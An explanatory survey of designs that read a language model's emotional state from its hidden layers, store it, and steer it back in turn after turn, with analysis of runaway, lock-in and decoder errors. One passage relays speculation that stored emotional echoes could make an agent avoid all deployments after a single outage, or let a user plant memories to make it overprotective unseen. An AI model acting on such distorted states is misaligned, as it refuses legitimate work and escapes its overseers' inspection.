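# Feedback drift when a language model's decoded mood is written back into it turn after turn

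## How a language model is given a mood that lasts

A language model is a program that continues text, and in a chat system it continues a conversation by writing the next reply. Some designers want such a system to have a mood, so that an insult or a kindness early in the conversation affects replies several messages later. One way to do this is to estimate an emotional state from the model's internal activity while it replies, store the estimate outside the model, and add it back into the model's activity when the next message arrives. This creates a feedback loop, because each stored estimate influences the activity from which the next estimate is made.

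Feedback drift is change in the stored mood that comes from the loop itself, not from the conversation. The mood may grow stronger with each pass until something limits it (runaway). It may also slide into lasting negativity, or persist after the conditions that produced it have ended or reversed (lock-in). No published experiment appears to have run the complete loop, which reads the mood from inside the model, stores it from one turn (a user message and the model's reply) to the next, and writes it back inside the model. The available evidence covers these parts separately, so any claim about the whole loop is an inference.

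"Mood" here means a number, or a short list of numbers, that represents an emotional state and affects the text the model produces. Calling this a mood does not imply that the model experiences anything.

### What passes from one token to the next

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of hidden layers. Each layer takes in this vector and adds to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

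Layers can also use information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. For each token, each layer computes a key and a value. Later tokens are compared with the key and take in the value where the match is good. The software caches the keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Only the text and this cache carry over from one token to the next. Because the text and the model's fixed weights determine the cache, an ordinary chat model cannot keep a mood that the transcript doesn't already determine. Adding a stored mood variable makes this possible.

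To connect that variable to the model, a designer needs to read from the hidden layers and write to them. The usual tool for reading is a probe, a small function that estimates a property from the hidden layers. The simplest probe is a direction v in the residual stream, and a token with residual vector h gets the score h · v, the dot product. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built a probe for sad versus happy by having each of eight models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two standing instructions, one for sad and one for happy. They averaged the residual stream over each answer, took the difference between the sad and happy averages, and rescaled it.

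Writing a mood into the model also uses a direction, called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream shifts the model's behaviour towards a concept. Martorell and Bianchi used their own probe directions this way, steering the two replies in each pair in opposite directions and asking an outside model which one better expressed the concept. The outside model chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the concept, so the same direction can be used for both reading and writing. However, the researchers fixed the amount of steering in advance rather than setting it from a stored reading.

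### How researchers extract an emotion vector

The most detailed account of such directions for emotions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic, the company that makes it. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through action, speech and circumstance.

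The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Within a story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over all the stories for one emotion, giving a vector a_e, and subtracted the mean ā over all the emotions:

v_e = a_e − ā

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common because they are stories. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together account for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

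The cleaned vectors follow meaning more than vocabulary. In one test, a user says they took Tylenol and feel great. The two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose.

The 171 vectors vary most along an axis that corresponds to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings. The second axis corresponds to arousal (how activated or calm the emotion is) and correlates at 0.66. This gives some support to designs that reduce mood to one or two numbers, but the reduction loses information, since the two axes together account for only about 41% of the variance among the vectors.

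Valence has replicated in other models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and no assistant training. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues) found peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, both smaller models. The evidence therefore favors valence over arousal for a designer who wants a single mood number that carries over between models.

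### Whether the model already has a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors are "locally scoped", meaning that at each token they reflect the emotion relevant to the present phrase or the one about to come, rather than persisting as a mood does in a person. On the user's tokens, this is usually the emotion the user seems to express. At the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, it is the tone of the upcoming reply. Across eight test prompts, activations at that colon correlated at 0.87 with activations over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

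Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), illustrates the point with fiction. While Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and at the end they may return to tracking the assistant's. *Meandering on Manifolds*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a result consistent with this in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations recorded at the end of each sentence of a short story shift as the emotional content of the plot changes.

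Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They wrote dialogues in which a preamble assigns a character one of 15 emotions, and the character then expresses it, hides it, or talks about something else. A classifier trained on the hidden layers identified the assigned emotion well above the chance rate of 6.7%. Its accuracy was 83% when the character was discussing other people and 39% when the topic was neutral, the condition most like a mood that lasts after its cause has passed. But the classifier did poorly on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

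They concluded that a lasting state, if there is one, is either encoded nonlinearly or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, from which attention can recover it when it matters. They do not rule out a persistent state that their probes missed. Their token-by-token results also come from a single model so far, and Hollowell reports that they have not been replicated in Gemma.

Good evidence supports the recovery mechanism. When a text describes one friend as calm and another as upset and later refers back to the first, activation along the vector for calm rises again at that reference, in the later layers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of much smaller models, traced how this kind of recall can work. Attention gathers a clause's sentiment at a token with no sentiment of its own, such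 as a comma or a name, and later tokens draw on that summary. Deleting the sentiment direction throughout the text removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Deleting it only at the commas removed 36%, nearly half as much.

One result, from Zhang and Zhong's *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), appears to contradict all this. They gave emotional messages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and let each write a reply of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to recover the message's emotion from the hidden state at a single position in the reply, giving it that position as an additional input. The original emotion stayed detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded quickly, although its representation lies close to that of anger.

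The two findings are compatible because the probes measure different things. Zhang and Zhong's probe estimates what the user expressed at the start. Suppose the user wrote an angry message about a cancelled flight. Three hundred tokens into the reply, the text is still about refunds, the tone is still apologetic, and attention still brings in material from the complaint. A classifier trained for the purpose can infer from any of these traces that the message was angry, even if the "angry" vector is inactive at that point. An assistant calmly listing refund options may well show a high value for "calm". Zhang and Zhong attribute the long persistence of anger and fear to the sympathetic or explanatory tone that a trained assistant keeps up after such messages. This way of reconciling the findings is an inference, because the studies used different models and different kinds of probe, but it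 needs no special assumptions.

Zhang and Zhong tested only single exchanges. The closest measurements for longer conversations come from Martorell and Bianchi, who followed 100 ten-turn conversations in each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They took probe scores for states such as wellbeing and interest at the start of each reply, and the scores for consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. Some of that correlation may reflect a shared topic, since each conversation kept to its own subject. When the researchers replaced the user's next message with an unemotional question about how long the previous answer had been, the score moved by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from where it would otherwise have been, and the correlation fell to 0.15.

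A designer who wants a mood that survives a change of subject therefore has reason to store it separately.

### The added loop on one example

In this example, a user complains that the assistant's last answer was useless and a waste of time, then asks three neutral questions about train times. The mood variable m is a single number for valence that runs from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant) and starts at 0. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

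While the model processes the complaint and replies to it, a probe called the decoder reads the hidden layers and returns a value for the turn, the reading r. Suppose r is −0.8. The reading might not be negative, because it depends on which tokens the decoder covers. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight test prompts, including a complaint much like this one, and in all eight the "loving" vector rose at the colon before the reply. A decoder that reads there might return a fairly warm value, whereas one that reads the user's words would pick up the user's annoyance.

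The system then moves the stored mood only part of the way toward the new reading, because most designers would not want one message to set it outright. The fraction of the gap it closes is the update rate, λ. With an update rate of one quarter, a reading of −0.8 moves the mood from 0 to −0.2. The system stores that number in ordinary memory, outside the model, until the next message.

When the first question about trains arrives, a component called the encoder turns −0.2 into a vector, for instance a small step along the valence direction towards the unpleasant end. The system adds this vector to the residual stream at one or more chosen layers as the model works through the turn. The size of the added vector is the injection strength. Sofroniew and colleagues state it as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, and in several of their tests strengths of a tenth or less changed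 the model's behaviour. The model's reply gives the train times correctly, but perhaps a little more curtly than it otherwise would.

The decoder then takes another reading. Nothing in the question was unpleasant, so without the injected mood the reading would have been 0. But the decoder may be reading layers that now contain the added vector, and the reply itself may be cooler in tone. Suppose the reading is therefore −0.1, half of the mood that the system wrote in. The mood then moves from −0.2 to −0.175, whereas without this feedback it would have recovered to −0.15. If the same proportion holds for the other two questions, the mood is about −0.13 after the third, compared with −0.08 without feedback. The mood still recovers from the complaint, but more slowly than the update rate would suggest.

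That outcome depends on the size of the echo. If the reading had come back at −0.2, equal to the stored mood, the mood would have stayed there for as long as the user kept asking about trains. At −0.3, the mood would have become more negative, even though nobody had been rude since the first message. Resetting the stored mood to zero might not undo the effect, because the curt replies remain in the transcript and the cache may still hold keys and values that the model computed with the vector added.

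## Systems and proposals that carry a mood from turn to turn

A stored mood is easiest to write into the prompt. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), for instance, keeps numbers for valence, arousal and dominance outside the model and describes them to it in words at each turn. Designs that write to the hidden layers usually lack another part of the loop. In some, the researchers set the mood and never read it. In others, the mood lasts for a single reply or comes back from storage unchanged. A few independent projects describe something close to the whole loop but publish no measurements of how the mood behaves.

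### A mood on a fixed schedule

The writing step works from one turn to the next, at least over short conversations. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tested it with a fictional texting partner who is sometimes warm and sometimes guarded. They wrote eight pairs of replies, each with a guarded and an eager version, and ran them through Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. They looked for single neurons whose activity differed between the two versions and chose one in layer 9. Raising its activation made the character more distant, and lowering it made the character warmer. At the main setting, this added a vector to the residual stream with 30% of the stream's typical length.

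In six-turn dialogues, the researchers switched the direction of the push between turns according to a schedule. Three other language models rated the replies without access to the schedule. By their ratings, the character moved the planned way in 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 planned switches. When a randomly chosen neuron followed the same schedule, the counts were 7, 9 and 8.

Each dialogue kept its own earlier replies, so a cold reply stayed in the transcript after the schedule turned warm, but the character still recovered. On a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), the raters' averages ran from 3.05 to 3.43 on cool turns and from 1.39 to 1.55 on warm turns, compared with 1.52 to 1.65 for the unsteered model. This is mildly reassuring about lock-in, but the researchers were steering towards warmth on those turns, so the result doesn't show how quickly a cold conversation would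 recover by itself. The mood also couldn't amplify itself, because the model's replies couldn't change the schedule.

The push affected the content of replies as well as their tone. When someone asked the character for 9 times 6, the unsteered model answered correctly in all three trials. With the distant setting at 30%, it answered correctly in one of three. In some steered replies, it dodged the question with "Who cares about math".

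### A mood that lasts for one reply

Reda and El-Metwally (2026), in *A Hormone-inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer language models (HELT)*, built a model that reads and writes its own mood but doesn't keep it. They started from T5-small, a model in which one stack of layers processes the input and a second stack writes the output. Between the two stacks they placed a block that estimates six numbers from 0 to 1, named after dopamine, serotonin, cortisol, oxytocin, adrenaline and endorphins. The block expands these numbers into a vector e and uses it to rescale the hidden states H, element by element:

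H̃ = H × (1 + αe)

Each entry of e lies between −1 and 1, and α lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the block can change an element by at most half. In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the resulting replies to those of the baseline T5 model 77% of the time.

For future work, Reda and El-Metwally suggest carrying the six numbers across turns as a running average of the old values and the new estimates. This is the update rule from the train example, but they didn't test it. The limit on the rescaling wouldn't guarantee stability, because it only caps how strongly a mood can affect any one reply, and a mood could still climb to an extreme and stay there.

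The block's position may help more. The block reads the hidden states before it changes them, so the mood it writes can't directly affect that reading. If the system added a running average, an old mood could reach the next reading only through the model's earlier replies, and only if the next input included them. This follows from the architecture, but no experiment has measured how much of the mood would return this way.

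### Glover's emotional echoes

Glover (2026) stored a model's emotional states from one situation and wrote them back in later ones, in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*. The idea comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who could explain which options were bad for them but still failed to avoid them. Damasio argued that they lacked the emotional signal that normally accompanies such knowledge. A language model with only a written record of past events might have a similar problem, and Glover tested whether restoring the emotional state would help.

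Glover used Gemma 3 1B, a small model even for this research. To find emotional states in it, Glover used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream and often matches a recognizable concept. Glover ran eight emotional texts and eight neutral ones through the model and found that 310 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features at layer 22 were strongly active on the emotional texts and almost inactive on the neutral ones. Because there were so few texts, some of these features may respond to dramatic writing in general.

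Writing back the full emotional pattern failed, because the features that all emotions share drowned out the differences, and every emotion produced the same output. Glover therefore kept only the 50 features whose activation in one experience differed most from the average over all the experiences. Multiplying each feature's activation by its direction and adding up the results gives a stored vector q, which Glover calls an echo. When the model later generates text, the system adds the echo to the residual stream h at layer 22, at every token:

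h′ = h + α · N · q / ‖q‖

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the echo, N is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the injection strength. The added vector therefore always has length αN. Glover set α to 0.05 in some tests and 0.20 in others.

As described, the method picks the 50 features from all 16,384, not just from the 310 emotional ones. An echo of a dog bite in a warehouse could therefore include features for dogs or warehouses. The echo would then carry some knowledge of the event along with the emotion, so the comparison between emotion and knowledge would separate the two less well than it appears to.

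A second stored record determines when an echo comes back. It uses layer 7, because early layers represent what is in a scene more than its emotional tone. The system marks each layer-7 feature with 1 if it is more active than its average and with 0 otherwise. It then compares two contexts through their lists of marks, b₁ and b₂:

similarity = (b₁ · b₂) / √(|b₁| |b₂|)

The numerator is the number of features marked in both contexts, and |b| is the number of marks in one list. This method was right in 19 of 20 test cases. It could distinguish a warehouse from a marketplace but was less reliable at distinguishing one warehouse scene from another.

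Glover compared four conditions: no memory, an echo alone, a written label describing the past events, and both together. In the first test, the system stored three frightening memories of a warehouse district (a robbery, a dog bite and a fall through a rotten floor) and three pleasant memories of a sunny marketplace. The model then continued stories set in seven places that resembled the warehouse district to varying degrees. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening each story was from 1 to 10, without knowing which condition had produced it. In the second test, the model chose between a blue path that had harmed earlier travellers and a safe red path. The story test used a strength of 0.05, and the choice test used 0.20.

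| Condition | Rise in threat per step of similarity | Threat at medium similarity | Threat in the marketplace | Good choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.56 | 3.45 | 2.45 | 20% |
| Echo alone | 0.80 | 4.88 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Label alone | 1.20 | 6.60 | 1.15 | 52% |
| Label and echo | 1.13 | 7.33 | 1.80 | 80% |

The echo alone made the stories track the resemblance more closely, with a slope of 0.80 against 0.56 (p = 0.011). Threat fell in the marketplace, where the pleasant memories matched, so the echo didn't simply make everything more frightening. The label had a larger effect, and adding the echo to it didn't steepen the slope further. In the marketplace, the stories with both were somewhat more threatening than those with the label alone.

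The echo alone, however, made almost no difference to choices. When the model also had the label, adding the echo raised good choices from 52% to 80%. Glover concludes that an echo strengthens the effect of knowledge but does not replace it.

The order of the options complicates that conclusion. Gemma tends to choose blue and to choose whichever option comes first. When the blue path came first, the label alone produced 10% good choices and the combination 70%. Each order had 20 responses per condition, so the totals imply that with the red path first, the label alone produced about 95% and the combination about 90%. The echo's whole advantage came from the blue-first order, in which both biases favoured the bad path. The echo may have helped the model act on the label, as Glover argues, or it may have weakened the biases enough for the label to prevail. Combining the label with a random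 vector of the same strength would help to separate these explanations, but none of the four conditions included one.

The echo had no effect on choices below a strength of 0.15, but at 0.20 about half of the generations wandered into unrelated stories. Glover's percentages cover only valid responses, so the 80% excludes these generations if they were counted as invalid. Letting the strength fade over the first 5 to 20 tokens made performance worse. The samples were small, with 40 responses per condition in the choice test and 20 per scenario in the story test.

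Chawla and Dhiman used a higher relative strength, 30%, and the replies stayed mostly coherent. A strength that works for one model, layer and direction may therefore not work for another, so a designer would need to measure it again for each system.

The biggest limitation for studying the feedback loop is that a stored echo never changes. The system doesn't update it from a reading of the model's state during recall, so Glover's experiment supports the claim that a stored state can influence later text but can't show whether that text would strengthen the stored state.

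The design suggests two ways a loop could form. An echo helps to produce frightening text, which could make the current scene look more like the remembered one if the system compares contexts again after that text has joined the conversation. The echo can't do this directly, because matching happens at layer 7, before the echo enters at layer 22. A more direct loop would form if the system recorded new experiences at layer 22 while an old echo was active, because each new echo would then contain part of the old one. Glover tested neither.

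Glover also did not show extinction statistically. In people, extinction is the weakening of a fear after repeated safe exposure. Glover thinks such a system must have some way for echoes to fade before anyone deploys it.

Glover's other warnings rest on argument rather than experiment. One bad experience could leave an agent with something like a phobia. A coding agent that once caused an outage might avoid all deployments, however rarely they fail. Biased experiences could produce a prejudice, because a few unpleasant conversations with one type of user would leave an echo that works like a justified warning. A malicious user could also plant memories, for instance by staging repeated crises to make the system overprotective. Routine checks of the text might miss this because the stored vector never appears in it. Glover would also keep emotional memory off during training, when hostile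 inputs and rejection signals could build up in it.

In a system that updated its echoes, each of these problems could get worse over time. A mistaken echo would affect how the model handled new situations, and those situations would supply the next echoes.

### The right emotion from the wrong event

Replaying a past emotion also depends on finding the right memory. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, tested this by storing 8,030 short texts, each labelled with one of 11 emotions, and asking 1,103 questions that each referred to one text. Searching by factual content found the right text 72% of the time, while searching by emotional similarity alone found it 4% of the time. The emotional search returned a text with the right emotion label for 29% of the questions, so for about 24% it returned the correct emotion from the wrong event.

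Factual search made the same kind of error less often. It returned the wrong text for 313 questions, and 107 of those texts happened to have the right emotion label, so a developer who checked only the label would have counted them as successes.

The researchers also tried estimating the emotion of each retrieved text again instead of using its stored label. This made the labels less accurate, replacing 207 of 897 correct labels with wrong ones and correcting only 13 of 206 wrong ones. Their estimator compared each text with typical examples of each emotion and did not read the hidden layers of the model that wrote the replies, so the error rate may not carry over to other decoders.

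Xie and colleagues then used the recovered emotion to shape the reply, either through a written label or by changing activations inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated each question separately, so no mood carried over to the next. In a system with a lasting mood, searching by emotional similarity could create its own feedback loop. A negative mood would bring back negative memories, including memories of unrelated events, and replaying them would make the mood more negative. Searching by factual content would weaken that loop because the current mood would no longer determine which memories are retrieved.

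### Projects that describe the whole loop

The closest description of a complete loop is of Lilly, a system that the engineer Ryan Mulligan built on Qwen3-8B. Lilly keeps an emotional state with eight values, for emotions such as joy, trust, fear and anger. It also stores steering vectors that it forms from the model's past activations. When a new message arrives, one component looks up similar past situations, combines the emotional states stored with them, and adds a blended steering vector at layers 14 to 18. The model's past activations therefore influence its current ones, which can in turn supply new steering vectors.

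The steering vectors also compete with one another. Their scores depend partly on what Mulligan calls affinity and partly on how recently the system used them. If affinity means similarity to the model's current activity, adding a vector could raise that vector's own score by making the activity more similar to it. The recency part of the score might counteract this by favouring vectors that have gone unused. Measurements over a long conversation would show which effect is stronger. Mulligan has released code for the main components and lists a preprint in preparation, but gives no results.

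*Aura*, an independent project for Mac computers, also adds an emotional vector to the residual stream. Its developer claims that the emotional state shapes the model's output and that the output updates the state. But the documentation doesn't describe any reading from the hidden layers. According to *How Aura works*, the program scores each user message using a list of about 250 emotion words and some patterns for features such as sarcasm and urgency. It then combines this score, weighted at 60%, with the load on the computer's hardware, weighted at 40%. A demanding background task could therefore change the mood even if the conversation stayed the same.

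Between sessions, Aura's emotional state drifts slowly back towards a baseline, which should limit how long a mood lasts. During a conversation, the program writes the mood into three places: the residual stream, the settings that control how the model picks tokens, and the prompt. If the mood began to reinforce itself, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible. The documentation reports 1,013 passing software tests from April 2026. Some of these confirm that mood affects output, for example that arousal predicts how random the model's word choices are, but none of the listed tests appears to follow the mood through a long conversation to see whether it settles.

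*Synthetic Cortex* is a project that its founder presented on the forum LessWrong. Its first version is a layer outside the language model that calculates simulated hormone levels from both the user's messages and the model's replies. These levels then affect later replies, which creates a feedback loop. The founder reports that this version achieved "homeostatic balance", meaning that it could regulate its own internal state. If so, it would have solved the central problem of drift, but the post contains no figures and refers readers to the project's website for test results.

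To support that claim, the project would need to disturb the hormone levels, continue the conversation, and show that the levels return to normal while the replies still affect them. The result also might not apply to the planned second version, which would move the mechanism into the model's hidden and output layers. Writing to those layers could affect later readings in ways that an external layer can't.

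A stored mood could act on attention instead of the residual stream. A designer could add a mood-dependent amount to the scores that weight earlier tokens, so that an unhappy mood, for instance, gave more weight to the user's complaints. The amount would have to differ between tokens, because attention converts the scores into proportions, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those proportions unchanged.

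In one version of this idea, the mood vector would learn alongside the model and change in response to prediction errors and other feedback. That could create another loop, since a mood that steered attention towards the wrong parts of the conversation might cause more errors, which would change the mood again. This version is only a sketch and has not yet been tested in an experiment.

### The designs side by side

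| Design | What it reads | What it stores | When the stored state changes | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and Dhiman | Nothing | Nothing; the researchers supply a schedule | No stored state; the push changes between turns | One neuron in layer 9 |
| Reda and El-Metwally | Hidden states of the input | Nothing yet; a running average is future work | No stored state; new values for every reply | Hidden states between the two stacks |
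| Glover | Layer 22 for emotion, layer 7 for context | An echo and a context record for each experience | Never, once recorded | Layer 22, when a similar context appears |
| Xie and colleagues | Text of the question and the stored memories | Past events with emotion labels | Never during the test | The prompt or the model's activations |
| Lilly (Mulligan) | Model activations and emotions from similar past situations | Eight emotion values, memories and steering vectors | While the system runs | Layers 14 to 18 |
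| *Aura* | User messages and hardware load | A lasting emotional state | During conversations and in the background | Residual stream, token-picking settings and prompt |
| *Synthetic Cortex* | User messages and model replies | Simulated hormone levels | While the system runs | An external layer now; hidden and output layers planned |

Of these designs, only Lilly appears to read a mood from hidden layers, keep it in lasting storage and write it back into hidden layers, and it has no published results. The designs with published experiments either don't store a mood or don't update it.

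The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could start two copies of the same conversation, one with a neutral stored mood and one with a negative mood, and send both the same neutral messages. If the moods converged, the loop would be stable under those conditions. If they stayed apart, the starting mood would have locked in, and if they moved further apart, the loop would be running away. Repeating the test without writing the mood back each turn would show how much of the difference came from feedback.

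The conversations would need to be fairly long. In the train example, the mood kept seven eighths of its value after each neutral question. At that rate it would take 18 turns to fall below a tenth of its starting value, which is three times the length of Chawla and Dhiman's dialogues.

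## Reading the mood, and the errors the decoder passes on

An occasional decoding error does little harm when the decoder only monitors a conversation. In a feedback loop, each reading helps set the mood that the encoder writes into the next turn, so an error can affect later turns. Systematic errors do the most harm because they push the mood in the same direction every turn. Random errors partly cancel, since an update rate of one quarter averages the mood over several turns.

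### How a probe produces a reading

The simplest decoder turns a residual vector h into a reading using a direction w and a constant b:

r = w · h + b

The designer chooses a layer, decides whether to read one token or average over several, and scales w and b so that, for example, typical happy text reads 1 and typical sad text reads −1. Researchers can find w by taking the difference between the average vectors for happy and sad texts, as Martorell and Bianchi did, or by fitting a classifier to find the direction that best separates the two groups. A decoder for several emotions has one direction for each and compares the scores.

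Accuracy depends on the layer. Zhang and Zhong's probes, which were small two-layer networks, did no better than chance on the input vectors, before the model had combined information across tokens. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy had already reached 64% in one model and 74% in the other. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which used linear probes, reports 64% on new texts at the best layer, the 11th. Accuracy was similar from layers 8 to 17 and declined towards the last layers. In *Emotion2Skill* (2026), accuracy rose later, from 16% at layer 16 to 37% at layer 24 in Qwen3-8B.

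Two other studies help show how much the figures depend on the task. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell pairs of emotions apart. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, probed Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time.

| Study | Model | Task | Chance or baseline | Best accuracy | Best layer |
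|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3-4B | Seven categories | 14% | 80% | 27 of 36 |
| Zhang and Zhong | LLaMA 3.2-3B | Seven categories | 14% | 78% | 14 of 28 |
| *Emotion2Skill* | Qwen3-8B | 27 emotions | 8% | 37% | 24 of 36 |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B | Pairs of emotions | 50% | Above 90% | 20 of 42 |
| Choi and Weber | Mistral-7B | Pairs of emotions | 50% | About 89% | 27 of 32 |
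| Kuli | Moshi | Four emotions and neutral | 20% | 61% | 10 of 32 |

Choi and Weber's figures overstate how well their probes work, because they trained and tested them only on texts whose emotion the model itself had named correctly. That was about 19% of texts for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the probes mostly faced clear cases. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, ran a harder test. They located the emotional directions using synthetic sentences, then tried linear probes on human-written text in five languages, including tweets, headlines and old German plays. Average accuracy was between 39% and 47%. A decoder will probably be less accurate in real use than in validation.

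### A constant offset

Suppose every reading is 0.1 too low. The decoder then reads a neutral conversation as −0.1, and the mood settles at −0.1 instead of 0. If the written mood also pushes the next reading in the same direction, the loop amplifies the offset.

Offsets arise easily because a score of zero has no natural meaning. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, ran 20 neutral factual sentences through four models and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average ran from 0.69 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.99 in Gemma 3 1B, so the vectors have a large component in common whatever the text is about. If c is that common component and d is the rest, then

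w · h = w · c + w · d

and the term w · c adds the same amount to every reading. The designer can cancel it by choosing b so that neutral text reads 0.

This only works if the neutral text resembles the conversations the system will have. In Claude, the "loving" vector tends to rise just before a reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found it active at that point in another twelve prompts, on subjects from a dog's death to a break-in. If a designer set the zero point using encyclopedia entries and then read the mood just before a reply, ordinary helpfulness could register as a good mood.

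An offset can also appear only with some kinds of input. The classifier that Kuli used to score Moshi's speech rates silence as sad, so Kuli left out clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice. A text decoder might likewise rate code, tables or one-word replies as sad. An hour of routine programming could then lower the mood even though nothing unpleasant had happened.

### Whose emotion the decoder reads

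Sofroniew and colleagues expected the user and the assistant to differ emotionally in eight prompts. In those prompts, activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with activations at the colon before the reply. Moving the decoder by a few tokens can produce an almost unrelated reading. Averaging over the whole turn mixes the two speakers in proportions that depend on how much each wrote.

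Training a probe specifically on the assistant's emotions would not solve this, because the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one, without a separate representation for the assistant. The same researchers generated dialogues in which they chose the human's and the assistant's emotions independently, then extracted separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's tokens. The vectors for the assistant's emotion while the assistant spoke closely matched those for the human's emotion while the human spoke. Both were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the other party's emotion. This was also true when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The decoder therefore also has to know who wrote each token.

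Even that is not enough when the assistant writes about someone else. If a user asks for help with a eulogy, the reply expresses grief, and a decoder applied to it would probably record a sad mood and carry it into the next, unrelated question. Decoding from the user's tokens can also give the wrong mood. In the Tylenol example, the "terrified" vector rises on the user's words even though the user is cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this rise as the model's assessment of the situation.

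### One emotion taken for another

Confusing two emotions matters more when one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. Anger and disgust overlapped almost completely in Zhang and Zhong's results, but both are unpleasant, so confusing them would barely change a mood variable that stores only valence. In Moshi, the hardest pair to separate was angry and happy, with 77% accuracy at the best layer, and confusing those two reverses the sign of the valence. If anger counts as −0.8 and happiness as 0.8, and the decoder misreads one angry turn in four as happy, angry turns average −0.4 instead of −0.8.

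Jeong found no small model in which the vectors for opposite emotions pointed in opposite directions. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the happy and sad vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.32, so text that moves the model along the sad vector also raises its happy score somewhat. Using the difference between the two scores should be safer than using either alone.

The decoder could also output a confidence score with each reading. Choi and Weber found that when a model named the wrong emotion, its activations tended to lie near the boundary between that emotion and the right one. Using distances from the boundary, their predictions of whether Gemma's answer was correct were right 78% of the time, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome. The gain is modest, and a score based on these distances wouldn't detect an offset, which can move a reading well away from the boundary.

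### Self-reading

If the decoder reads a layer that already contains the encoder's vector, part of its reading is the stored mood itself. Let s be the conversation signal, the part of the reading that comes from the conversation. If one unit of written mood raises the probe's output by 0.6, then

r = s + 0.6m

On a neutral turn, s is 0, but the decoder returns −0.3 when the mood is −0.5. With an update rate of one quarter, the mood moves to −0.45, whereas an accurate reading of 0 would have brought it to −0.375.

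A designer can calculate in advance how much the added vector will raise the mood reading at the layer where it enters. Suppose a linear probe gives an average reading of 1 for happy text and −1 for sad text. Moving the residual stream from the sad average to the happy average then raises the reading by 2. If the encoder adds 30% of that difference for a mood of 1, the reading rises by 0.6. Another linear probe with the same calibration would show the same rise, as long as the encoder writes along the difference between the averages. Later layers transform the added vector, so the designer has to measure the effect there.

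The closest measurements come from Jeong, who added emotion vectors at every layer of nine small models. Activation along the chosen emotion always moved in the intended direction. For "happy", the increase in raw score ranged from 16 in base Llama 3.2 3B to 7,591 in base Gemma 3 1B. Jeong attributes much of the difference to Gemma's vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The results support the idea that self-reading exists but don't show how large it is on a calibrated mood scale.

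A strong enough written vector can determine the reading almost completely. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusts the steering at each layer until a probe's output reaches about 0.9999 or 0.0001. It evaluates the generated text separately, because reaching the target doesn't guarantee good text. A mood decoder applied to a model steered this way could output an extreme mood while the conversation remained ordinary.

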